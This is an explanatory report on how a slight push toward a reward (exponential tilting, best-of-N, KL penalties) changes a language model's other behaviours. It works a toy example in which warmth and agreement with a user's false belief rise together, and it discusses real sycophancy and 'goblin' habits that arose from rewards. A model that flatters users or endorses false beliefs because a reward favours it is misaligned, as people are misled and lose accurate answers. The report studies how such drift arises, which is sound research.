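# How a small amount of optimisation toward a reward changes what a learned system does

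## The system, the reward and what counts as a small push

A language model writes text in response to other text, partly by chance, so two people who ask the same question will usually get different answers. Once a model has learned to imitate human writing, developers commonly train it further with a reward, a number that scores each answer, to make high-scoring answers more likely. Making an answer more likely also makes all of its features more likely, including its tone, length, accuracy and choice of words. This report is about what else changes in a model, and by how much, when a developer pushes it only slightly toward a reward.

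After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this unintended habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality, one of the styles users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to favour answers with creature words over answers to the same task without them. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which answers with the habit went into later training data, so the growth over several models is not the effect of a single small push.

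A year earlier the company had updated GPT-4o, adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and the company began to withdraw it three days after release. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in check. Because the changes shipped together, the episode cannot show how much of the shift the thumbs ratings caused. A case small enough to calculate by hand helps with that kind of question.

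### Four answers to a false belief

A prompt, x, is the text a model receives, whether a single question or a long conversation. A response, y, is what the model writes back. The model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible responses to each prompt, and the base policy, π0, is the policy before the push. A reward, r(x, y), assigns a number to each pair of prompt and response. These definitions follow Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026). Their paper, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, also defines a behaviour statistic, g(x, y), which measures how strongly a response shows some behaviour. Often g is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's choices between responses.

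Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and adds that they think it is London. A real model could produce an enormous number of replies, but this example uses only four, with probabilities and rewards invented to keep the arithmetic short.

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Agrees | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects plainly | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrects warmly | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
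| Agrees plainly | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agrees warmly | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Warmth and agreement are a realistic pair. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models to write more warmly. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The team also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and these did about as well as before or better, so retraining alone probably didn't cause the errors. The models learned by imitating rewritten examples rather than from a reward, so the results are evidence that the two behaviours can change together, but they don't show what a reward does to them.

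The mean of a quantity is its average over the responses, each weighted by its probability. For the reward in the table that gives

0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.4.

The mean of a yes-or-no behaviour is the rate at which it occurs. Agreement and warmth each have a rate of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

The variance measures spread: take each response's distance from the mean, square it, and average the squares. The four rewards lie −0.4, 0.6, −0.4 and 1.6 from their mean, so the variance is

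0.5 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 2.56 = 0.44.

Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.66 and has the same units as the reward.

The covariance of two quantities is the average, across responses, of one quantity's difference from its mean multiplied by the other's. It is positive if the two tend to be high in the same responses and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. For agreement and warmth, the products for the four possible combinations, weighted by how often each occurs, are 0.045, −0.042, −0.042 and 0.049, which sum to 0.01. This is close to zero because warm responses agree with the user only slightly more often than responses overall, one in three against three in ten. The covariance between a behaviour and the reward matters most here, because a light push changes each behaviour roughly in proportion to it.

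### How far a policy has moved

To call a push small one needs a measure of how much the policy has changed. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the new policy π from the base policy:

KL(π ‖ π0) = sum over responses of π(y) × ln(π(y) / π0(y)).

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat because it uses the natural logarithm. With many prompts, one averages the divergence over them.

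*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) includes a two-response model that helps show how large a nat is. The two outputs are equally likely, and only one earns a reward. If we draw twice and keep the better draw, the probability of the rewarded output rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5, or about 0.13 nats. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.14 nats. The common phrase "KL distance" is therefore imprecise, because a true distance would be the same in both directions. The term is used, with that caveat, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

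### Ways to push

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the standard formulation in this literature. The developer maximises the mean reward minus a weight times the KL divergence from the base policy, so a gain in reward is worthwhile only if it exceeds the penalty for the drift it causes. The best policy under this objective multiplies each base probability by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results to sum to one, which is called exponential tilting. The tilt strength β is one divided by the penalty weight, so a small push means a small β and a heavy penalty.

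The formulas below use β for the tilt strength, as Shapira and colleagues do. Beirami and colleagues and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) instead use β for the penalty weight, so a large β in those works means very little push.

A small penalty weight can also correspond to a very large tilt. The experiments in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used weights between 0.03 and 0.1 on models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. A weight of 0.05 corresponds to a β of 20, which in the London example would give the top-scoring response all but about four billionths of the probability. Training may stop long before it reaches that optimum, so the weight alone does not determine the size of the push. Weights also can't be compared directly across the two training algorithms used in these experiments, because PPO (proximal policy optimisation)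 included the penalty in the reward, token by token, while GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) applied it as a separate term.

Best-of-N does not change the model. The developer draws N responses to a prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest reward. N = 1 applies no push, so the smallest push available is N = 2. Beirami and colleagues extend the formula to fractional N but remark that it is not obvious how to sample from the result. They also prove that the divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which earlier papers had taken to be its exact value. The bound is 0.19 nats for N = 2 and about 6 nats for N = 1,000. In the London example, best-of-2 raises the mean reward from 1.4 to 1.7 and produces a divergence of 0.098 nats. This is only half the bound because the two draws have equal rewards more than half the time, and the reward then favours neither.

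A few gradient steps are another kind of small push. A neural network's outputs depend on its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, and a gradient step shifts them in a direction that raises the mean reward. "Small" here means that the steps are short and few. KL divergence is a poor guide to either the length or the number of steps, because it grows with the square of the change. According to a derivation in *LoGRA* (2026), halving an update cuts the predicted KL to a quarter. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports a similar pattern over whole training runs of GPT-3-type models, where KL grew roughly as the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty. At that rate, a run that is a tenth complete has reached about a hundredth of its final divergence.

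Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence, measured in nats, to compare the sizes of pushes made by different methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimisation. They point out that a policy can change a lot in ways that don't affect the reward, while a tiny but well-aimed change may alter behaviour substantially. KL does give a consistent scale for comparing pushes made with the same method.

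### The reward has no natural unit

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the tilt, which depends only on differences in reward between responses. Human comparisons determine a learned reward only up to such a constant, as Shapira and colleagues note, but this ambiguity doesn't affect the tilt.

Multiplying the rewards, however, changes the effect of a given β. With β = 0.1, tilting raises the odds of the response worth 3 against a response worth 1 by a factor of exp(0.2), or 1.22. If we multiply the four rewards by 10, making them 10, 20, 10 and 30, and keep β at 0.1, the factor becomes exp(2), or 7.4. Whether a β of 0.1 is small therefore depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying β by the reward's standard deviation gives a number without units, which is 0.066 for the original rewards and 0.66 for the larger ones.

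Rescaling the rewards doesn't affect best-of-N, which uses only the ranking of the responses, and that ranking stays the same. It can also have little effect on gradient training. Gao and colleagues judged that rescaling would probably have made no difference to their reinforcement learning runs, because Adam, the rule that turned gradients into steps, cancels the overall scale of the objective. This reasoning applies only to runs without a KL penalty, as most of theirs were, because larger rewards would outweigh a penalty.

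The scale causes most trouble when a developer adds a small extra term to the main reward. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, trained a small language model on 30 competition mathematics problems, eight answers at a time. An answer earned +1 if it matched the majority's answer and −1 if it did not. Answers in the majority could also gain or lose up to 0.05 depending on statistics of the model's predictions, such as how confident they were. This adjustment looks negligible next to the gap of 2 between matching the majority and not matching it.

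But GRPO, the training method they used, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers agree, they receive the same main reward, so subtracting the mean removes it and leaves only the extra term. Suppose that term is +0.02 for four answers and −0.02 for the other four. After the division, the values are +0.94 and −0.94, the same as if there were no extra term and four answers had matched the majority answer while four had not. Shrinking the term to 0.002 gives the same result. Without the extra term, the reward would not push the model at all when a group is unanimous. When the answers disagree, the size of the extra term does matter, though its influence depends on how they split. Gwak and Ritter add that the divided rewards alone do not determine how far the parameters move, since later stages of the algorithm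 limit the step.

The same division can amplify noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) used a learned reward with many close scores and found that omitting the division improved both the quality and the variety of the responses.

If we keep the rewards in the London example between 1 and 3 and tilt with β = 0.1, the mean reward rises from 1.40 to about 1.45. The divergence is 0.002 nats, about a fortieth of the divergence for best-of-2. This is a small push by any of the measures above. Agreement and warmth both start at a rate of 0.3, and the response with the highest reward shows both. Which of the two rises faster?

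## Exponential tilting: the least change that buys a given gain in reward

Tilting the London example raises warmth more than agreement. At β = 0.1, we multiply each base probability by exp(0.1 × reward) and divide the four results by their sum, 1.153. Agreement rises from 0.3 to 0.3088 and warmth from 0.3 to 0.3290. At β = 1, agreement rises to 0.474 and warmth to 0.647.

| Response | Reward | Base | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
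|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects plainly | 1 | 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.252 |
| Corrects warmly | 2 | 0.2 | 0.212 | 0.274 |
| Agrees plainly | 1 | 0.2 | 0.192 | 0.101 |
| Agrees warmly | 3 | 0.1 | 0.117 | 0.373 |

The two plain responses have the same reward, so their probabilities stay in the ratio five to two at every β. Agreement gains less than warmth because one of the two agreeing responses has the lowest reward and loses probability, while both warm responses gain.

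### Why the best policy is a tilt

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. The developer looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = sum of π(y) r(y) − (1/β) × sum of π(y) ln(π(y) / π0(y)).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, the standard device for maximising something under a constraint. Here the constraint is that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

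r(y) − (1/β) × (ln(π(y) / π0(y)) + 1) + λ = 0,

which rearranges to ln π(y) = ln π0(y) + βr(y) + a constant. The constant is the same for every response, so its only job is to make the probabilities sum to one. Taking exponentials, and writing πβ for the solution,

πβ(y) = π0(y) exp(βr(y)) / Z(β), where Z(β) = sum of π0(y) exp(βr(y)).

Z(β) is the normaliser, the 1.153 of the example.

A zero derivative does not by itself prove that πβ is the best policy, or the only best one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) settles both points with algebra alone. The formula for πβ implies that r(y) = (1/β) × (ln(πβ(y) / π0(y)) + ln Z(β)). If we substitute this into J, the base policy cancels and leaves

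J(π) = (1/β) ln Z(β) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ πβ).

The first term is the same for every π. The second is zero when π equals πβ and negative otherwise, so the tilt is the unique maximiser.

Training rarely reaches the exact maximiser. Shapira and colleagues treat the tilt as an idealisation that algorithms such as PPO approximate if they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible network. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) bounds the error for any policy whose KL divergence from the base is no greater than the tilt's. If the policy's mean reward is within ε of the tilt's, its KL divergence from the tilt is at most βε. At β = 0.1 in the London example, a shortfall of 0.01 allows a divergence of at most 0.001 nats. But the whole tilt gains only 0.046 in reward and diverges from the base by only 0.0023 nats. A policy could therefore miss about a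 fifth of the gain, and its divergence from the tilt could be more than 40% of the tilt's divergence from the base. For light optimisation, the bound is useful only when the shortfall is small relative to the gain.

The formula is much older than language models. Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, credit it to 1983 work by the probabilists Donsker and Varadhan. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, also finds it in control theory and earlier reinforcement learning, and says that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

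### The smallest change for a given mean reward

The tilt also solves a problem that doesn't mention a penalty. Suppose a developer wants a certain mean reward and wants to disturb the base policy as little as possible. Write E_q[r] for the mean reward under a policy q, and m(β) for the mean reward under the tilt. Since ln(πβ(y) / π0(y)) = βr(y) − ln Z(β), averaging under any q gives

KL(q ‖ π0) = KL(q ‖ πβ) + β E_q[r] − ln Z(β).

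When q is the tilt itself, this becomes KL(πβ ‖ π0) = β m(β) − ln Z(β). Subtracting one line from the other leaves

KL(q ‖ π0) = KL(πβ ‖ π0) + KL(q ‖ πβ) + β (E_q[r] − m(β)).

If q has the same mean reward as the tilt, the last term is zero, and q lies further from the base than the tilt does by exactly KL(q ‖ πβ). Dymetman proves this case. If q has a higher mean reward, the last term is positive, so q is even further from the base. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) includes this case.

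In the London example, best-of-2 reaches a mean reward of 1.70 at a divergence of 0.098 nats from the original system. A tilt with β of about 0.545 reaches the same mean reward at 0.087 nats. The difference of roughly 0.01 nats is the divergence of best-of-2 from that tilt, as the identity implies.

"Smallest" here means smallest in KL divergence from the base, in that direction; a different measure of distance would generally select a different policy. With many prompts, the solution also depends on how the developer limits the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) limits the average over prompts, which leads to the same tilt strength, β, for every prompt. Yang and colleagues limit the divergence for each prompt separately, so β varies, because a prompt whose responses have nearly equal rewards needs a larger β to reach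 the same limit.

### Mean and variance from the normaliser

The logarithm of the normaliser, ln Z(β), contains everything needed to describe how reward responds to the tilt. Its derivative is Z′(β) / Z(β). Differentiating the sum that defines Z brings down a factor of r(y), so

d ln Z / dβ = sum of r(y) π0(y) exp(βr(y)) / Z(β) = m(β),

the mean reward under the tilted policy. A second differentiation gives the mean of r² minus the square of the mean of r, again under the tilted policy. This is the variance of the reward, V(β). The slope of the mean reward is therefore V(β), and because a variance cannot be negative, the mean reward never falls as β rises. It stays level only if every response the base policy can give has the same reward.

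In the London example, the mean reward rises from 1.40 at β = 0 to 1.446 at β = 0.1 and 2.02 at β = 1. The variance first rises, from 0.44 at β = 0 to 0.73 at β = 1, because the response with reward 3 starts out rare and becomes common. As β grows without limit, the probability of that response approaches 1, the mean approaches 3 and the variance shrinks to zero.

The divergence follows from the same two quantities. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) differentiates KL(πβ ‖ π0) = β m(β) − ln Z(β). The product rule gives m(β) + βV(β) for the first term, the second contributes −m(β), and the total is

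d KL / dβ = β V(β).

At β = 0 this slope is zero. For a small tilt the variance has barely changed from its base value, σ², so integrating from zero gives

KL ≈ β²σ² / 2,

and integrating the slope of the mean reward gives a gain of about βσ². Eliminating β from these two results,

gain in mean reward ≈ σ × √(2 × KL).

With β = 0.1 and σ² = 0.44, the approximations predict a divergence of 0.0022 nats and a gain of 0.044. The exact values are 0.0023 and 0.046. At β = 1, the predicted divergence is 0.22 nats but the exact value is 0.335, mostly because the variance grows as β increases.

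Gourabathina and colleagues use the linear estimate as a fallback in a method that steers an image generator toward a target mean reward. The method scores a handful of rough preview images and uses the scores to estimate the smallest tilt strength β that reaches the target. If no preview scores above the target, no finite strength can reach it, so they set β to the shortfall divided by the variance of the preview scores, which is the rule "gain = βσ²" solved for β. They note that the method doesn't sample from the tilted distribution exactly, because the previews are rough and there are few candidates.

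### Why the first nats buy the most

Dividing the slope of the mean reward, V(β), by the slope of the divergence, βV(β), gives the reward that each additional nat buys:

d m / d KL = 1 / β.

This holds exactly at every strength, as long as the rewards are not all equal. Reward rises at a rate of 10 units per nat at β = 0.1, 1 unit per nat at β = 1, and half a unit per nat at β = 2. In the London example, moving from β = 0 to β = 1 raises reward by 0.62 and adds 0.34 nats of divergence. Moving from β = 1 to β = 2 raises reward by slightly less, 0.60, and adds 0.88 nats.

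Moving a little probability from a poor response to a good one raises the mean reward in proportion to the amount moved. Divergence is smooth and has its minimum at the base policy, so for small shifts it grows only with the square of that amount. The penalised objective subtracts 1/β for each nat of divergence, so its optimum is the point where the mean reward is rising at exactly 1/β per nat.

If the rewards under the base policy are normally distributed, tilting does not change their variance, so the approximations are exact. Karczewski and colleagues extend this to two rewards that are jointly normal. With the tilt strength absorbed into each reward, the KL divergence between the two tilted policies is half the variance of the difference between the rewards. If the difference between a substitute reward and the intended one has 10% of the intended reward's variance, tilting by the substitute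 gives a policy whose divergence from the intended tilted policy, in nats, is a tenth of the base policy's.

### A ceiling for every method

The square-root relation describes what a light tilt achieves. There is also an upper bound of the same form that covers every policy, however a developer produced it, provided that very high and very low rewards are rare enough under the base policy. The usual condition is that the reward is sub-Gaussian, which means that for some constant s and every number t,

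ln Z(t) − t m(0) ≤ t²s² / 2.

For a normal distribution, the two sides are equal when s = σ, so the condition requires the reward's tails to be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s.

The proof takes three lines, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a version of it. Let q be any policy and K its divergence from the base. Since KL(q ‖ πt) cannot be negative, the identity used above implies

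K ≥ t E_q[r] − ln Z(t).

Rearranging, applying the sub-Gaussian condition and dividing by a positive t gives

gain ≤ K / t + t s² / 2.

The left side does not depend on t, so we may choose the t that makes the right side smallest. That is t = √(2K) / s, and the bound becomes

gain ≤ s × √(2K).

Mroueh emphasises that no better algorithm can exceed this limit, because it depends only on the reward's distribution under the base policy. The limit can be exceeded if the reward has heavier tails. For the "sub-gamma" class, which lies between normal and exponential tails, his bound has an extra term proportional to K. Measured curves of reward against KL begin with roughly the square-root shape, as Aouad and colleagues recount, though with a learned reward they later depart from it.

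Expanding the condition for small t shows that the constant s must be at least the standard deviation σ, and for lopsided rewards it is larger. In the London example at β = 1, the tilt gains 0.62 but σ√(2K) is only 0.54, so a bound with σ in place of s would be false. Mroueh also gives a bound for rewards confined to an interval, in which s is half the interval's width. For rewards between 1 and 3, s = 1 and the bound on the gain at β = 1 is 0.82. Learned reward models usually put no limits on their scores, as he points out, so in practice someone has to check how the tails behave rather than assume it.

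### Tilting more than once

Suppose a developer tilts a base policy by a reward with strength β₁, then tilts the result by the same reward with strength β₂. The second tilt multiplies π0(y) exp(β₁r(y)) by exp(β₂r(y)). The exponents add, so the result is a single tilt of the original base with strength β₁ + β₂. Ten tilts at strength 0.1 therefore give the same policy as the β = 1 column of the table above, where agreement is 0.474.

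Although the strengths of those ten tilts add, the total divergence is much larger than the sum of the individual divergences. If we measure each tilt from the policy just before it, the ten divergences sum to about 0.03 nats, but the final policy is 0.335 nats from the original base, more than ten times as far. A limit on the divergence of each update, with the reference policy reset every time, therefore permits much more movement from the original base than the sum of those limits. The result assumes exact tilts and a fixed reward. If the reward changes between steps, the exponent becomes β₁r₁(y) + β₂r₂(y), a tilt by a mixture of the two rewards.

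Even repeated tilting cannot produce a response y if π0(y) is zero, because zero multiplied by any finite factor is still zero. Nor can tilting reduce a positive probability to zero, because an exponential is never zero. Language models ordinarily give every sequence of tokens at least a minute probability, so exact zeros arise mainly when a sampling rule discards unlikely tokens. A tilt can multiply a response's probability by at most exp(β × the gap between the highest and lowest rewards). With β = 0.1 and rewards from 1 to 3, that factor is 1.22, so a response that the base policy gives once in a million times would appear at most 1.22 times in a million.

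### Best-of-N reweights by rank

Best-of-N also multiplies base probabilities by a weight that increases with the reward, but the weight depends on rank. Let U(y) be the reward quantile of a response, the probability that a fresh draw from the base policy scores no higher. For y to win, one of the N draws must produce it and the other N − 1 must all score lower. If ties never happen, this gives

probability under best-of-N = π0(y) × N × U(y)^(N−1).

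Shapira and colleagues use this weight to express the change in a behaviour as a covariance. The result is exact only if two draws never tie, though they describe it as exact without that condition. Drawing the same response twice counts as a tie. Ties are common in the London example, where the weight would make the probabilities for N = 2 sum to 1.54. Beirami and colleagues give a formula that works for any finite set of responses with distinct rewards. The probability of selecting y is the N-th power of the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, minus the N-th power of the probability that it scores strictly lower. For the warm agreement this gives 1² − 0.9² = 0.19. Long responses rarely repeat word for word, so the simpler weight is usually accurate for them if the reward model also gives different responses different scores.

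Without ties, U is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base policy, and the divergence is an integral over u from 0 to 1:

KL = ∫ N u^(N−1) ln(N u^(N−1)) du = ln N + (N − 1) ∫ N u^(N−1) ln u du.

The last integral equals −1/N, so the result is ln N − (N − 1)/N, the bound that Beirami and colleagues proved, which is 0.193 nats for N = 2. Ties can only lower this value, because they discard some of the information in the ranking. Mroueh makes this precise and shows that the formula is exact when rewards are continuous and no two responses have the same reward. With this formula, the ceiling above on the gain is 0.62s for N = 2 and 3.4s for N = 1,000, so 500 times as many samples raise it by a factor of about 5.5.

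Even at N = 2, best-of-N gives weights from 0 for the worst responses to 2 for the best, whereas a tilt can be as light as the developer likes. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) analyses a softer version that allows smaller changes. It draws N responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × reward). This method approaches ordinary best-of-N as β grows and the tilt as N grows. A short expansion shows that for small β it changes the policy like a tilt of strength β(N − 1)/N, which is β/2 for two draws. The paper's KL bound is very loose in that range. For N = 2, β = 0.1 and rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.049 nats, while the actual divergence is about 0.0001.

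For long responses and large N, the two methods can become nearly the same. Yang and colleagues prove that the mean rewards of the two methods converge as responses lengthen, for a model that draws each token independently and a reward that adds up token by token. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the convergence to models whose tokens depend on earlier ones, but shows only that the divergence per token approaches zero. In both results N grows exponentially with the length of the response, so neither covers the case of two draws.

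Best-of-2 and exponential tilting can produce different behaviour even when they reach the same mean reward. In the London example, both reach 1.70 when the tilt uses β = 0.545. The tilt multiplies the odds of a higher-reward response over a lower-reward one by 1.72 for each unit of reward between them. Best-of-2 multiplies those odds by 2.3 between rewards of 1 and 2, but by only 1.2 between 2 and 3. The warm agreement has a reward of 3, so it gains more from the tilt. The probability of agreement ends at 0.37 under the tilt and 0.33 under best-of-2.

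## Covariance with reward: which behaviours move, and how fast

Under a light tilt, the frequency of each behaviour changes with β at a rate equal to the behaviour's covariance with the reward. In the London example, this covariance is 0.28 for warmth and 0.08 for agreement, so warmth initially rises 3.5 times as fast. Both start at a frequency of 0.3. At β = 0.1, this rule gives 0.328 for warmth and 0.308 for agreement, while the exact values are 0.3290 and 0.3088.

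A quicker way to compute these covariances is to subtract the product of the means from the mean of the product. The mean product is 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.7 for warmth and 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5 for agreement. The product of the means is 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42 in both cases.

### Why the slope is a covariance

Write G(β) for the mean of a behaviour statistic g under the tilted policy. From the formula for the tilt,

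G(β) = A(β) / Z(β), where A(β) = sum of π0(y) g(y) exp(βr(y)).

Shapira and colleagues differentiate this ratio with the quotient rule, which gives

dG / dβ = A′/Z − (A/Z) × (Z′/Z).

Differentiating A or Z brings down a factor of r(y). So A′/Z is the mean of g × r under the tilted policy, A/Z is the mean of g, and Z′/Z is the mean reward. The right side is therefore the covariance of g and r under the tilted policy. At β = 0 the tilted policy is the base policy, and for small β

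change in g ≈ β × Cov(g, r).

This is the first-order prediction. If g is the reward itself, the covariance is the variance of the reward, which gives the earlier result that the mean reward rises at the rate V(β).

If a behaviour has positive covariance with reward, a sufficiently light tilt is guaranteed to increase it. Shapira and colleagues prove that this holds for every positive β up to some β₀, but the theorem doesn't give a value for β₀.

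Covariance also determines how much each behaviour moves for a given divergence. Divide it by the standard deviations of g and r and the result is the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. Since the divergence of a light tilt is about β²σ²/2,

change in g ≈ correlation × standard deviation of g × √(2 × KL).

Warmth and agreement have the same standard deviation, 0.46, but warmth has a correlation of 0.92 with the reward, while agreement has a correlation of 0.26. Warmth therefore rises almost as fast under a light tilt as any behaviour with a rate of 0.3 could.

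### Exact changes for a tilt and for best-of-N

The change in a behaviour at any β, large or small, is also a covariance. Subtracting the base mean of g from A/Z and putting both over Z leaves

change in g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z(β),

with the covariance taken under the base policy. For agreement at β = 1, the covariance is 0.935 and Z is 5.389, so agreement rises by 0.174, from 0.3 to 0.474. The first-order prediction is a rise of only 0.08, because exp(βr) is far from a straight line over this range.

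Shapira and colleagues prove a matching formula for best-of-N:

change in g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is a response's reward quantile. Like the weight N × U^(N−1) behind it, this formula is exact only without ties.

With two draws and a yes-or-no behaviour, a short argument gives the same result and also covers ties. The reward can change the behaviour's rate only when one draw shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. If p is the base rate, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Choosing at random would keep the response with the behaviour half the time, so

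change in rate = 2p(1 − p) × (win rate − 1/2),

where the win rate is how often a response with the behaviour outscores one without it, counting a tie as half a win. Every warm response in the London example outscores every plain one, so warmth has a win rate of 1 and rises by 0.21. Agreement has a win rate of 0.571 and rises by 0.03. Best-of-2 therefore raises warmth seven times as much as agreement, double the ratio for a light tilt. Part of agreement's advantage under the tilt is the size of the warm agreement's lead over the other responses, and best-of-2 discards that information.

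### The gap in mean reward

For a yes-or-no behaviour, the covariance splits into two factors that are easier to interpret. Let μ₁ be the mean reward of responses with the behaviour and μ₀ the mean reward of those without it. The mean of g × r is pμ₁, and the overall mean reward is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀. Hence

Cov(g, r) = pμ₁ − p × (pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p) × (μ₁ − μ₀).

| Behaviour | p(1 − p) | Mean reward with it | Mean reward without it | Covariance |
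|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.21 | 2.33 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Agreement | 0.21 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 0.08 |

A light tilt makes a behaviour more common if responses with it have a higher mean reward than responses without it (μ₁ − μ₀ > 0), and less common if their mean reward is lower.

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no behaviour. It peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. With a gap of 1 and β = 0.1, a behaviour at 50% rises by about 2.5 percentage points, while one at 1% or 99% rises by about 0.1 points. A tilt moves probability from one group of responses to the other. If the behaviour is nearly universal, few responses remain from which to take probability. If it is very rare, the tilt multiplies its probability by only a modest factor, so it stays rare. Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy. A model that answers confidently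 regardless of what the user believes has p(1 − p) near zero, so even a reward biased toward agreement barely changes its behaviour.

In relative terms, though, the rare behaviour in that example has grown by a tenth, from 1% to 1.1%. Its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), rise at a rate equal to the gap, whatever p is. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, work through a case with two possible responses, where the gap never changes. Equal tilts then add equal amounts to the log-odds, so the behaviour's frequency follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at both ends and quickly in the middle. With a gap of 1, going from 1% to 50% takes a total β of 4.6.

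The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way of turning human comparisons into rewards. Under this model, the difference in reward between two responses equals the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. If people's choices fit the model exactly and there is enough data, the gap for agreement is the average of these log-odds over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. Shapira and colleagues point out that the gap can be negative even when people prefer agreement in most such pairs, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement.

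Two methods of mild optimisation toward the same reward can move a behaviour in opposite directions. Suppose the base policy corrects the user half the time, always in the same words, and otherwise picks one of ten equally likely agreeing responses. People prefer each of seven agreeing responses to the correction 60% of the time, and each of the other three 10% of the time. The rewards of the seven are therefore 0.41 above the correction's, and those of the three are 2.20 below it. On average, the agreeing responses have a reward 0.38 below the correction's, and a tilt with β = 0.1 lowers agreement from 0.5 to 0.492. But best-of-2 raises it to 0.6, because when one sample agrees and the other corrects, the agreeing one has the higher reward 70% of the time.

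### A behaviour can rise without earning any reward

A behaviour can covary with the reward without affecting it. If we lower the reward for the warm agreement in the London example from 3 to 2, every plain response has a reward of 1 and every warm response a reward of 2, whether or not it agrees. Agreement still has a covariance of 0.01 with the reward, because it has that covariance with warmth, so a light tilt still slowly makes agreement more common.

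The speed depends on how often the base policy produces the two behaviours together. If the base probabilities are instead 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, in the same order as before, agreement and warmth still each have a rate of 0.3, but two thirds of the warm responses agree with the user. The covariance is then 0.11, so agreement rises eleven times as fast under the same reward.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this kind of change hitchhiking. They simulated it with a table of probabilities instead of a neural network, covering 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each. A response's chance of reward depended only on its hidden quality. They also gave some responses a trait that was either more or less common among high-quality responses. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more frequent when it was positively associated with quality and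 less frequent when the association was negative, even though the trait itself had no effect on reward.

Their other illustration, the long-tailed widowbird, is less convincing. They present the male's half-metre tail as a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it. But in the 1982 experiment they describe, the biologist Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to some males' tails, and those males had more success in mating. This is evidence that longer tails improve mating success, though it doesn't show whether those males left more surviving descendants.

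A behaviour can also become rarer even though the reward includes a bonus for it. If agreeing earns an extra 0.2 but agreeing responses score 0.5 lower on everything else, they score 0.3 lower overall, and a light tilt toward the reward makes agreement rarer. Predicting which way a behaviour will move therefore requires sampling responses from the base policy and comparing the scores of those with and without the behaviour, as well as reading the reward's specification.

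### Covariance within prompts and across them

The covariance in all these formulas is across responses to the same prompt. With many prompts, both Shapira et al. and Lu and Jiang calculate it for each prompt separately and then average. Calculating a single covariance over the pooled responses can give a very different answer.

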